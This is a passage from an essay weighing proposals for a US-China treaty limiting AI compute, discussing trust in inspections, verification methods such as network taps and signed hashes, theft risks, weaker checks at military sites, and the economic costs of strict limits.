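In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to the claim that Plan A would work without trust, because the two countries would still have to trust the initial declarations of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. He adds that many of the necessary systems don't exist yet, and that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give a country a reason to stay in the agreement when the balance of power shifts.

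Plan A's supporters accept some of this. Alexander estimates that the verification technology is one to two years away and expects that the deal could eventually collapse, as earlier arms control agreements have. He would use the years it lasts to make AI safer. That reasonably answers the objection that no agreement lasts, but it makes the time needed to undo a limit matter more, since both countries might start converting data centers the day the deal ends. Scher and colleagues address trust by having the United States and China each run its own verification program, with access to everything the treaty's technical body collects. Neither country would then have to rely on a single set of inspectors, although both would still depend on access to each other's sites.

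Inspectors could steal trade secrets, customers' data or military information. Checking bandwidth limits carries less of this risk because it only requires counting bytes. More thorough systems record the traffic itself. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that the owner would keep the recordings, and the inspecting country would receive only signed hashes, short codes that would expose any later change to the recordings. The inspecting country could then pick random samples for the owner to enter into a secure facility, which would report only what both sides had agreed to disclose. If this works, it would remove much of the risk of theft, but both countries would have to be confident that the facility doesn't leak information.

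Military and intelligence sites are harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive checks there, and they concede that other members might consider this unfair. It would also make monitoring weakest at the sites that governments control directly.

Stricter limits have greater drawbacks. A software monitor costs little, but tight limits could slow some kinds of inference, and Scher and Thiergart accept that operators might have to stop generating images and video at many sites. Removing backend networks would also waste equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars at a large site, unless permitted training sites could use it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge much larger drawbacks to their treaty as a whole, including lost benefits from better AI, losses in financial markets and the end of the US lead. They accept these because they believe superintelligence could cause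 human extinction, so readers who think that risk is remote will probably find the drawbacks too great.

Scher and colleagues also considered going further by shutting down existing chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for a breakout. But they decided that the extra warning time wasn't clearly worth everyone losing today's AI services.
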